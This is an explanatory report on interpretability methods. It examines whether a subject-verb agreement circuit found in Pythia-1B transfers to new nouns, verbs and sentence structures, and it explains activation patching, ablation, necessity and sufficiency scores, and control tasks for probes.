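# Do circuits found in language models depend on particular words? Tests with new nouns, verbs and sentence structures

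## What a circuit is and what lexical memorisation would mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers who study how these networks work inside often look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts that they claim each produce one behaviour, such as putting "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. To find a circuit, they run the model on sentences that call for the behaviour, here called the discovery set, and look for the parts that drive the output. The sentences usually come from a few templates and a short word list. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used pairs like "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are".

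Suppose such a search finds a few parts that control the verb. They might track grammatical number for any subject. Or they might matter only for "key", "cabinet" and the other nouns on the list, or only for sentences where a short phrase stands between noun and verb. We can't use the discovery set to tell which is true, because all its sentences use the listed words and the same structure. We need to test sentences from outside the set, and to be careful about what success on them would prove.

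### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. A rare word like "preposterous" may be split into three tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. "Key" and "keys" are separate entries in this lookup table, and nothing in the input marks one as the plural of the other, so training has to store that information somewhere in the model's numbers.

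Each position in the sentence then carries its vector up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it computes nothing itself, and every part of the model reads from it and adds its own output back in. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer makes two additions (leaving aside a rescaling step):

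h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes circuit research feasible, because a researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum and see what changes in later layers.

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with "We were sitting on the river bank", where the position of "bank" takes in a lot from "river" and little from "were". In "The key to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", so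 one head, or several heads in sequence, must carry the grammatical number of "key" three positions to the right.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. A first matrix turns the stream into a much longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix writes the result back to the stream. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that attention mostly routes information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve stored facts. If a model stores something about the word "key" in particular, an MLP block is a natural place to look for it.

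Circuits can be described at different levels of detail. Pythia-1B, one of a family of models built openly for research, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and an MLP block of 8,192 neurons. That makes 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons in total. In this report, "component" means a head or a whole MLP block, not a single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead study features, which are patterns across many neurons, typically directions in the space of activations. Solinsky and Pakhomov extracted features from the small model Pythia-70M and found some that correspond to "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb". When they removed these from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

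### Patching and ablation

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a piece of that graph. Researchers have to intervene on parts to decide which ones belong in the circuit, because a part can register a property without using it for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the features that activate on plural nouns in Pythia-70M have no effect on the verb when changed.

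The standard intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves its activations, the numbers that each part outputs. She then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet", replacing one component's activation at one position with the saved one. If the model's preference moves from "are" towards "is", that component carries information that affects the choice of verb. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches one attention head at a time to study agreement, and measures how much each replacement raises the score of the verb form that fits the first sentence.

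Swapping position by position works most cleanly when the two sentences line up token for token, which is one reason word lists are short. Yao and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both singular and plural. A discovery set built this way leaves out longer or rarer nouns that the tokeniser would split.

Unlike patching, which swaps information, ablation removes it. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many sentences, and checks whether the model can still do the task. Using zero is cruder, since the component may never output zeros in ordinary use. Using the average keeps what the component always contributes and removes what is specific to the sentence. The choice can affect the results, though Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions with both methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

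None of this requires researchers to test a circuit on sentences outside the original dataset. Barez and colleagues write that in circuit research of this kind, a dataset of queries defines the capability, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit could fully recover that performance and still depend on the dataset's vocabulary.

### The grammar of the test sentences

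In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "The author laughs" and "The authors laugh". Researchers test this agreement largely with sentence types from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018). Marvin and Linzen wrote templates with slots for nouns and verbs, then filled the slots from short lists in every combination, which gave them about 350,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

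Agreement is easy when the subject is right next to the verb and harder when something separates them, such as the prepositional phrase in "The farmer near the parents smiles". Here "parents" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly produce "smile". "The key to the cabinet is" has no attractor because both nouns are singular, so a model could get it right by matching the nearest noun or by always choosing "is". Marvin and Linzen therefore included all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns.

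A relative clause adds a second verb to the sentence. In a subject relative clause, the noun being modified is the subject of the clause's verb. In "The officers that love the skater smile", for example, the officers do the loving. In an object relative clause, the noun being modified is the object of that verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". This structure is the hardest of these because two nouns come before two verbs, and "love" has to agree with "parents" while "swims" has to agree with "farmer". Matching each verb to the nearest noun before it works for "love" but not for "swims". Always choosing the first noun in the sentence fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where "smiles" agrees with "officer".

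### Lexical memorisation

The term comes from research on lexical inference, the task of judging whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that received the vectors of two words and learned from labelled pairs. They found that the classifiers did not learn the relation between the two words. If the training pairs include dog–animal, cat–animal and horse–animal, all labelled "yes", a classifier can do well by learning to answer "yes" whenever the second word is "animal", ignoring the first word. They named this lexical memorisation.

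A random division into training and test pairs hides the problem, because "animal" appears in both sets and a memorised answer for it still improves the score. Levy and colleagues therefore divided the vocabulary so that no word from the training pairs occurred in the test pairs, which made a memorised answer for "animal" useless. But the classifiers had also learned what the vector of a typical category name looks like, and they tended to accept mismatched pairs such as dog–furniture. So testing on new words rules out memory for individual words, but not every way of ignoring the relation.

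For subject–verb agreement, the counterpart of the memorising classifier is a model tested by Marvin and Linzen that only counted sequences of up to five words in a 90-million-word corpus. It scored 79% on the easiest sentences, where the subject comes right before the verb. When a noun–verb combination never occurred in the corpus, the model chose whichever verb form was more frequent overall. A recurrent network trained on the same corpus scored 94%. Transformers can store word pairs too. Elhage and colleagues point to the direct path from a token's vector to the output, which seems to store pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

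The analogy with Levy's classifiers is imperfect. Those classifiers had no labelled examples for the test words, whereas a language model's training text contains practically every common English noun. Leaving "recipe" out of the discovery set therefore makes it new to the search for the circuit, but not to the model. Only an invented word like "wug" is new to both, or nearly so, since "wug" has long appeared in linguistics textbooks.

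### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a circuit "generalises to new words", the report could mean any of these:

1. The model handles the new words correctly.
2. The same circuit does the work on the new words.
3. The circuit contains no word-specific storage.

We can check whether a model handles a sentence correctly by observing its behaviour, without looking inside it. Correct handling isn't guaranteed. In the studies that Chang and Bergen collected, mostly of models that are now old, agreement accuracy varied with the particular noun and verb, and error rates exceeded 30% for infrequent verbs in grammatical but meaningless sentences.

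A model can also get every verb right while using different circuits for different words. For example, one head might carry number for objects like keys and another for people like farmers. A researcher who searched with "key" would find only the first head, and ablating it would not affect the model's verb choice in "The farmers near the parent smile". Something similar happens with single neurons, at least on other tasks. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and copying a name from earlier in the sentence, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then measured how much of each circuit consisted of units that recur in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% with one search method and 78.4% with another for heads and MLP blocks, but only about 4% for single neurons.

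The high figure for components is weaker evidence than it looks. Ablating one task's component circuit hurt the other tasks about as much as its own, largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in all the tasks' circuits. A component can recur across words just because the model needs it for nearly everything. Whether "the same circuit" handles a new word therefore depends a good deal on how finely one divides the model.

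Even if the same parts handle every noun, they may still contain a list of words. No spelling rule gives the number of English plurals like "men" and "geese", so the model must store it word by word. If an early MLP block stores this information and belongs to the circuit, patching and ablation will show the same circuit handling "key", "goose" and "recipe", even though that circuit contains a lookup table. Yao and colleagues left the first MLP block at the subject out of their Pythia-1B circuit because ablating it badly damaged the model in general, and they suggest that this block may construct the number feature that the circuit then transports. If so, their circuit could lack word-specific storage only because it excludes the block that does the storing.

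Models may use some of the same components to apply a general rule and to recall memorised cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared models' circuits for noisy examples they had memorised with their circuits for new examples they had to solve. The circuits for solving appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorising. The tasks were reasoning problems, so the result applies to grammar only by analogy. If agreement works the same way, the components that apply the rule also help recall particular cases, and evidence that a circuit applies the rule does not show that it stores nothing about particular words.

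Most of a circuit's practical value depends on whether the same circuit is responsible for the behaviour on new words. A circuit is supposed to explain the model ("these parts carry the subject's number to the verb") and to predict it (ablate them, and agreement should fail on any sentence of the same kind). If the parts matter only for the words used to find the circuit, the explanation covers only a few dozen nouns, and the prediction for "The recipe for the sauces" is wrong. Anyone who uses the circuit to edit or monitor a model will apply it almost entirely to sentences that its discoverers never tried.

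## How a transfer test is built and scored

A transfer test measures how far a circuit found on one set of sentences performs the same function on others. The researcher first decides what should be new about the test sentences, writes pairs of them, and confirms that the model gets them right. She then intervenes on the unchanged circuit and compares the effect with that of intervening elsewhere in the model. A mistake at any step can make the circuit look more or less general than it is.

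### Choosing what to hold out

The easiest choice is to hold out only sentences. Li and Subramani measured accuracy on 200 examples per task that they had not used to find their circuits. In their basic test, Yao and colleagues used 400 sentence pairs to find the circuit and 192 different pairs to evaluate it, but both sets take their subjects from the same 16 nouns, such as "guard", "doctor" and "farmer". This kind of split can expose a circuit that depends on particular combinations, such as "guard" followed by "near the doctors", but a circuit that works only for those 16 nouns will pass.

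In a lexical split, the discovery and test sentences share no words of the class being tested. Yao and colleagues wrote one by putting 13 new subjects, including "lawyer", "nurse" and "painter", into the original template. They also tested new verbs by keeping the same sentences but scoring 36 pairs such as runs/run instead of is/are, was/were and has/have. New nouns test the start of the circuit, where grammatical number enters, and new verbs test the end, where the model chooses a verb form. A lexical split can show whether a circuit stores individual words, but not whether it depends on the shape of the sentence, because "The nurse near the doctors" has its subject and verb in the same places as "The guard near the doctors".

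A structural split keeps the words and changes the construction, for example to "The guard that the doctor liked". Yao and colleagues also made smaller changes, such as adding "Apparently," at the front, which moves the subject to the right without changing its relation to the verb. That would expose a circuit that tracks the second word of the sentence. But if the test reuses the nouns used to find the circuit, as theirs does, a circuit that works only for those nouns will still pass.

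A joint split puts new words in new structures, and it can catch failures that the other two splits miss. Suppose a circuit contains two routes, one that carries the grammatical number of any noun but only across a prepositional phrase, and one that works in any structure but only for the 16 familiar nouns. The circuit passes the lexical split by the first route and the structural split by the second. It fails only when a new noun appears in a new structure, as in "The nurse that the doctor liked". A researcher still needs all three splits, because if she ran only the joint split and saw a failure, she wouldn't know whether the words or the structure caused it.

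Yao and colleagues also took 80 sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The origins of Imagism are". None of the subjects is among the 16 discovery nouns. Most still have a prepositional phrase after the subject, so they are closer to a lexical split in natural prose than to a joint split.

### Minimal pairs and the model's own accuracy

The test sentences come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the property under study, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The researcher replaces activations from one sentence, the base, with activations from the other, the source. Because these two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, any difference in the model's choice of verb must come from that.

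The test set should contain as many singular subjects as plural ones. If most are singular, a model that always prefers "is" will score well. Balance also matters for ablation that replaces activations with their average, because a balanced average favours neither form. An average over mostly singular sentences still pushes the model towards "is", so the ablation leaves in some of the information about number that it should remove.

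Before testing the circuit, the researcher checks that the model can do the task. Yao and colleagues count a pair of sentences as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both. If they scored each sentence separately on a balanced set, a model that always preferred singular verbs would get about half right. Their models did prefer singular verbs, whatever the subject, at steps 256 and 512 of a 143,000-step training run. None of them reached 2% when scored by pairs, so at that stage there was no agreement for a circuit to produce.

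The researcher then freezes the circuit, keeping the heads and neurons found during discovery and adding none after seeing the test results. She still has to decide where each part applies in a new structure. Yao and colleagues define their circuit by roles in the sentence, with some neurons at the subject and others at the position where the model predicts the verb. So in "Apparently, the guard near the doctors", the subject neurons move along with the subject. However, in the bare sentence "The guard", the model predicts the verb at the subject itself, so it doesn't need to carry the subject's number to a later word. A lower score there could reflect this difference even if the circuit doesn't depend on particular words or constructions.

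Ablation also requires choosing which sentences the averages come from. Yao and colleagues used the discovery sentences for the original template and the evaluation sentences for new structures. This is sensible because an average taken from one structure may be an unusual input in another, but it means that the intervention, unlike the circuit, uses some information from the test set.

### The agreement gap and two ratios

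Yao and colleagues score everything with one quantity, the agreement gap G:

G = average over pairs of [log p(verb that fits the base) − log p(verb that fits the source)]

For the pair above, the gap is the log probability of "is" minus that of "are". It should be positive on the base sentence (G_base) and negative on the source sentence (G_source). With natural logarithms, a G_base of 3 means that the right verb is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one.

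Two more runs on the base sentence give G_ablated, with the circuit's activations set to their averages, and G_swapped, with the circuit's activations taken from the source. From these come the two scores:

necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

Necessity is 100% if ablating the circuit removes the model's preference altogether, and negative if ablation makes the preference stronger. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping the circuit's activations changes the model's preference as much as swapping the subject noun does. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency over faithfulness, the more common measure, because faithfulness requires ablating everything outside the circuit, and it is hard to say what that should include for a single head.

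The following invented figures show the odds of "is" against "are" for a circuit tested on the nouns used to find it and on new nouns.

| Invented example | Discovery nouns | New nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence, model intact | 20 to 1 (G = 3.00) | 3 to 1 (G = 1.10) |
| Source sentence, model intact | 1 to 20 (G = −3.00) | 1 to 3 (G = −1.10) |
| Base sentence, circuit ablated | 2 to 1 (G = 0.69) | 1.3 to 1 (G = 0.26) |
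| Base sentence, circuit swapped | 1 to 8 (G = −2.08) | 1 to 2.2 (G = −0.79) |
| Necessity | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 85% | 86% |

For the discovery nouns, necessity is (3.00 − 0.69) / 3.00 and sufficiency is (3.00 + 2.08) / 6.00. For the new nouns, both ratios are almost the same, although the model's preference between verbs is far weaker. Multiplying every gap by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged because the factor cancels. The ratios measure the share of the model's preference that passes through the circuit, not the strength of that preference. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern with their new verbs, where the gap shrank but sufficiency held. A report of transfer should therefore give the gap and the model's accuracy alongside the ratios.

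When the gap is close to zero, the ratios are meaningless. If G_base is 0.05 and noise takes G_ablated to −0.05, necessity is 200%. Yao and colleagues left the earliest training checkpoints out of their table of attention heads for this reason.

Averaging over words can hide lexical memorisation, because the average doesn't separate a general mechanism that is slightly incomplete from one that misses particular words. In a test with 13 new nouns with equal gaps, a circuit that carries 85% of the preference for every noun scores 85% on sufficiency, but so does a circuit that works perfectly for 11 nouns and not at all for the other two. A test for lexical dependence therefore needs a score for each noun.

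### Controls

Ablating any part of a model may do some damage, even if the part has nothing to do with the task. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of parts from outside it, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. To calculate necessity, they subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating the random set, then divide the result by the intact model's accuracy. Yao and colleagues calculate necessity from log probabilities and subtract no control, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

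A random set is a weak control. A stricter one is the circuit for another task. In Li and Subramani's study, for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, this control did nearly as much damage as the task's own circuit, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for another. With only the random control, a transfer test on such a circuit could show a large effect on new nouns that isn't specific to agreement.

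A swap test also needs a control in which the noun changes but its number doesn't. For example, a researcher can copy the circuit's activations from "The farmer near the doctors" into "The guard near the doctors". The model should still give "is" a higher probability than "are". If that changes, the circuit is carrying something about the noun besides number. Yao and colleagues made this comparison for the parts outside their circuit, copying in activations from sentences with the same grammatical number and from sentences with the opposite number.

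If a circuit appears to transfer everywhere, the test may be unable to detect a failure. To check for this, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, built a positive control, a case where the right answer was known. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue required copying a token from earlier in the prompt and the other required ignoring the prompt and answering from a memorised list. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the paper's search and transfer tests detected the difference. They also found that scores depend heavily on whether the evaluation keeps only the circuit's own connections or everything its components send out.

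### What each outcome licenses

Both the model and the circuit can succeed or fail on the new sentences, which gives four outcomes.

| | Circuit transfers | Circuit does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model succeeds** | The same circuit does much of the work on the new sentences. It may still contain stored facts about words. | Other parts do the work on the new sentences. The claim shrinks to the discovery words or structures. |
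| **Model fails** | The circuit carries relevant information that doesn't lead to the right verb, or the search has learned the task itself. | No conclusion about the circuit, since there is no correct behaviour for it to explain. |

A circuit's failure on a test pair is evidence against it only if the model itself handles that pair correctly. If a model treats every unfamiliar noun as singular, it doesn't produce plural agreement after an unfamiliar plural noun, so ablating the circuit can't remove that agreement. A researcher may drop such pairs and score the rest, but the result then applies only to words the model handles, and she should report how many pairs she dropped. The verdict in the top right cell also needs care, because using the wrong position or an unsuitable average can lower the score of a circuit that does transfer.

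Another invented example shows how the seemingly paradoxical result in the bottom left cell can occur. A model has a strong bias towards singular verbs. Its gap for "is" over "are" is +3 after a singular subject and +1 after a plural one, where it should be negative. Swapping the circuit's activations moves the gap from +3 to +1.2, so sufficiency is 1.8 / 2, or 90%, even though the model would write "is" after every subject. The circuit does carry information about grammatical number, but the bias outweighs it. This interpretation is only safe if the search for the circuit couldn't have created the effect.

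### When the search itself memorises words

Search methods differ in how closely they can fit the discovery set. Patching 128 heads one at a time and keeping the best leaves little room for memorising, while choosing a few neurons out of 131,000 leaves more. Some methods go further by training on the discovery set. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses an optimiser to find a direction in activation space that carries a chosen variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Any method trained on a short word list can fit those particular words instead of the variable.

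Researchers met this problem earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A probe might do well because the activations encode parts of speech, or because it has memorised that "walk" is a verb. To distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

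Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe got 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra flexibility barely helped on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the probe still scored 97.2% on parts of speech but fell to 80.6% on the random labels.

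Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech data. But the method has a weakness, because accuracy on the random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) showed this by running a control task on an untrained model, where that accuracy dropped substantially.

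Another objection, from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that a plain lookup table solves the control task with no learned parameters at all. The table returns the stored label for any word in the training data and guesses the commonest label for the rest. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test tokens that are new words) × (share of test tokens without the commonest label)

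In a made-up example where 5% of the test tokens are new words and the most common label covers 15% of tokens, the table scores about 96%. The paper uses this formula to argue that control tasks are trivial. The formula is also a good argument for lexical splits, because when every test word is new, the table's score drops to 15% without random labels.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised the same problem for methods that intervene on the model. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for the task and trains an alignment map, a function that translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables. She then swaps the value of one variable between two inputs and checks whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS allows only linear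 maps, in effect rotations of activation space. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task if the map is unrestricted.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so they tested whether it could. Their task used prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name. For the map they used a reversible neural network with up to eight layers. On untrained Pythia models with random weights, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. The map also fitted, though less well, the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully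 trained model of 410 million parameters.

An untrained network has no circuit for working out who received the mango, so the map must have learned to do that itself from the information about the prompt held in the network. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, so splitting the data by sentence did not reveal the problem.

When they used training and test sets that shared no names, the map failed to generalise and its accuracy on the test set was low. They conclude that transfer beyond the training data should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. This was a single additional experiment on one task, but it showed that a lexical split can reveal memorisation in the search that testing on ordinary held-out examples had not detected.

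When a non-linear map fails on new names, the fault may lie wholly in the map, so the failure doesn't show that circuits in trained models depend on particular names. Sutter and colleagues found cases where even a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps may also learn the task themselves. So when a trained search finds a direction that fails on new words, the cause may be either the model or the search. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful check, because a high score on the trained model proves little if the search also scores well on the untrained one.

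### Words that common designs leave out

Yao and colleagues applied the single-token rule to their discovery set, their held-out nouns and verbs, and the subjects from Wikipedia, so none of their tests includes words that a tokeniser splits. The model might well need to process split nouns differently. A noun's number may be visible only on its last token, and the model may have to combine the tokens before it can represent the noun that the verb must agree with.

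The 13 held-out nouns also resemble the 16 discovery nouns in that they all name people by what they do and form the plural with "-s". "Nurse" probably has a vector much like that of "doctor". A circuit that depended on occupation nouns as a class would pass this lexical split, much as the classifiers of Levy and colleagues could accept the pair dog–furniture. The Wikipedia sentences, with subjects like "symptom" and "budget", are a better test of whether a circuit depends on occupation nouns.

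The other limit is that held-out words are new to the search but not to the model. If a circuit transfers to "lawyer", then the grammatical number that the model stored for that noun in pretraining reaches the verb by the same route. To test whether the model can work out the number of a noun that was not in its training data, a researcher needs nonce words such as "wug". These run into the single-token limit, since a tokeniser will usually split an invented word. If the circuit fails on "wugs", the cause could be the word's novelty or the split. A researcher can separate the two by adding rare real nouns that the tokeniser splits into the same number of pieces. If the circuit works on those and fails on "wugs", novelty is the likelier cause.

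## New nouns and verbs in a subject-verb agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues found their agreement circuit in Pythia-1B using 16 subject nouns and six verb forms. The circuit controlled the verb almost exactly as well when they tested it with 13 other nouns, and again with 36 new pairs of verb forms, so it isn't limited to the original words. However, these tests provide much more evidence about some parts of the circuit than about others.

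### The parts of the circuit

The circuit consists of ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons at that position. The attention head is the eighth in the fourteenth of 16 layers, which Yao and colleagues label L13 H7 because they count layers and heads from zero.

The ten subject neurons are in layers 1 to 12 and act as plural detectors. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. None of the ten marks a subject as singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov saw the same asymmetry in Pythia-70M.

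The head outputs 256 numbers, but nearly all of its effect on agreement comes from a single direction in that space. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). Swapping only the component along it between the singular and plural sentences gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for swapping the head's whole output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect (−3%). The head gets some of its information from the preposition rather than directly from the subject, and the link to the preposition has about half the effect of the link to the subject.

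Three of the eight prediction neurons favour the correct verb. One activates after plural subjects, where it raises "are", "were" and "have" and lowers "is", "was" and "has". The other two activate after singular subjects, so by this point the model does have a signal for the singular. The remaining five favour the wrong verb, and ablating all five widens the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted the circuit to represent what the model does.

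Together the 18 neurons and the head have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Yao and colleagues ran the same interventions on the head plus every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 115,000 in all, and got a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. When they instead left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of the other neurons with those from random sentences whose subject had the opposite number, the gap hardly changed, going from 3.48 to 3.54. They don't claim to have found the complete mechanism, since another head, L15 H2, also carries some of the number signal.

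### How the search worked

Yao and colleagues tested all 128 heads on the 400 sentence pairs of the discovery set by intervening on each head at the position where the model predicts the verb. They scored each head by its necessity or its sufficiency, whichever was lower. L13 H7 scored highest at 67%, followed by L15 H2 at 14%.

Testing every neuron this way would take far longer, so they ranked the neurons with relevance patching, a method that estimates many effects at once:

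score = average over pairs of [v × ∂g/∂v]

Here v is the neuron's activation on the base sentence, g is the agreement gap for that pair, and ∂g/∂v is how fast g grows as v increases. To reduce noise, this rate was calculated on a simplified copy of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its activity favors the correct verb.

Estimates from rates of change can miss components that affect the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a similar estimate on Pythia-70M, and for one set of sentences it identified only one of three plural features in the first MLP block. The other two also had a strong effect on the verb when changed by a realistic amount. Yao and colleagues confirmed the effect of their candidate neurons by intervention, but that can't reveal neurons the estimate missed.

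They also chose some of the circuit's neurons by hand. Before the ranking, they had used DAS to find a direction for grammatical number at each layer, and they added a few neurons whose output pointed along these directions, which gave 21 candidates. They then repeatedly dropped the neuron whose removal had the least effect, until 18 remained. They say that the process involved judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist.

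All of these choices used the same 16 nouns, so the results on other nouns matter a lot.

### How the circuit changed during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement early. It got 99% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000 and 95% at the end, but the circuit shrank during training. Yao and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked subject neurons they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to about 21 at step 18,000, and ended at about 31. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal at first, but by step 18,000 L13 H7 carried more than any other head.

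In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the leading head changed in six, and no two runs ended with the same one. So a circuit's heads and neurons are specific to one trained model. The general arrangement could still hold across models, with some part of the model detecting number at the subject and a late head moving that information to the verb.

Yao and colleagues ran their word tests only on the final circuit, so we can't tell whether the circuit shrank because a rule replaced memorisation. They mention the parallel with grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a sparser, more general one. The 555 neurons at step 2,000 might have included different neurons for different nouns, or they might all have been doing the same job for every noun. Testing the early circuit on held-out nouns would help to distinguish these possibilities.

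### The results for new words

Yao and colleagues tested the circuit on new nouns such as "lawyer" and new verb pairs such as runs/run by swapping the whole circuit's activations between the two sentences of each minimal pair.

| Test | Gap on base sentence | Gap after swapping the circuit | Gap on source sentence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 3.48 | −2.32 | −3.48 | 83% |
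| 13 new nouns | 3.69 | −2.26 | −3.58 | 82% |
| 36 new verb pairs | 2.19 | −1.51 | −2.16 | 85% |

For the new nouns, the calculation is:

sufficiency = (3.69 + 2.26) / (3.69 + 3.58) = 5.95 / 7.27 = 82%

A gap of 3.69 means that the right verb is about 40 times as probable as the wrong one. After the swap, the wrong verb is about ten times as probable as the right one. Changing the noun from singular to plural, or the reverse, raises that ratio to about 36. So the swap reverses the model's choice, but less strongly than changing the noun does. The same was true with the original nouns.

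The model's initial preference was weaker for the new verbs, about 9 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model distinguishing less strongly between the forms of improbable verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov saw something similar in Pythia-70M. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot", though both probabilities were below 0.01%. They found that such errors were common among improbable verbs and absent among probable ones.

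These scores are averages, and there are none for individual words. If the circuit scored the usual 83% on twelve of the nouns and failed completely on the thirteenth, and all the gaps were equal, the average would drop to about 77%. The actual figure was 82%, so a complete failure on one noun is unlikely unless the circuit did unusually well on the others. A failure on one of the 36 verb pairs would be harder to detect, because it would lower the average by only two or three points.

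The table also lacks necessity scores, so the circuit might be able to control the verb after "lawyer" even if the model normally relies on something else for that noun. But on the 80 Wikipedia sentences, ablating the circuit gave a necessity of 73% and swapping it gave a sufficiency of 82%, both close to the original scores. Few of these sentences have subjects that name people, so a circuit that depended on such nouns would probably have scored much lower.

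### Which parts the tests cover

The score of 82% is mainly evidence about the head, because swapping the whole circuit at once sets the head's output to its value in the other sentence, and the ten subject neurons can't then change it. If these neurons did not respond to "lawyers" at all, and the head got its plural signal for that word from other neurons, the swap would still copy the plural signal into the singular sentence and the verb would still change.

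The verb test has the same problem with the head's output, which also reaches neurons outside the circuit and the final step that turns the model's activations into word probabilities. Swapping the head could therefore change "runs" to "run" even if the eight prediction neurons affected only forms of "be" and "have". To find out whether these neurons affect other verbs, a researcher would have to swap them on their own and score the new verbs. To test the new nouns, she would have to swap the ten subject neurons on their own.

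Yao and colleagues also recorded the activations of the ten subject neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, each placed after "The". Each neuron averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns and around −0.1 on singular ones. Six of them separated singular from plural better than any other neuron in their layer. In these models a position receives no information from later words, so the neurons would respond to the noun in the same way if the sentence continued with "near the doctors".

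This survey covers far more nouns than the intervention test, and its results make it unlikely that the neurons respond only to the original 16. But it records activity without measuring any effect on the verb, so the evidence is persuasive only when the two tests are combined. The intervention results show that the ten neurons affect agreement for the original nouns, and the survey shows that they respond to hundreds of others in the same way.

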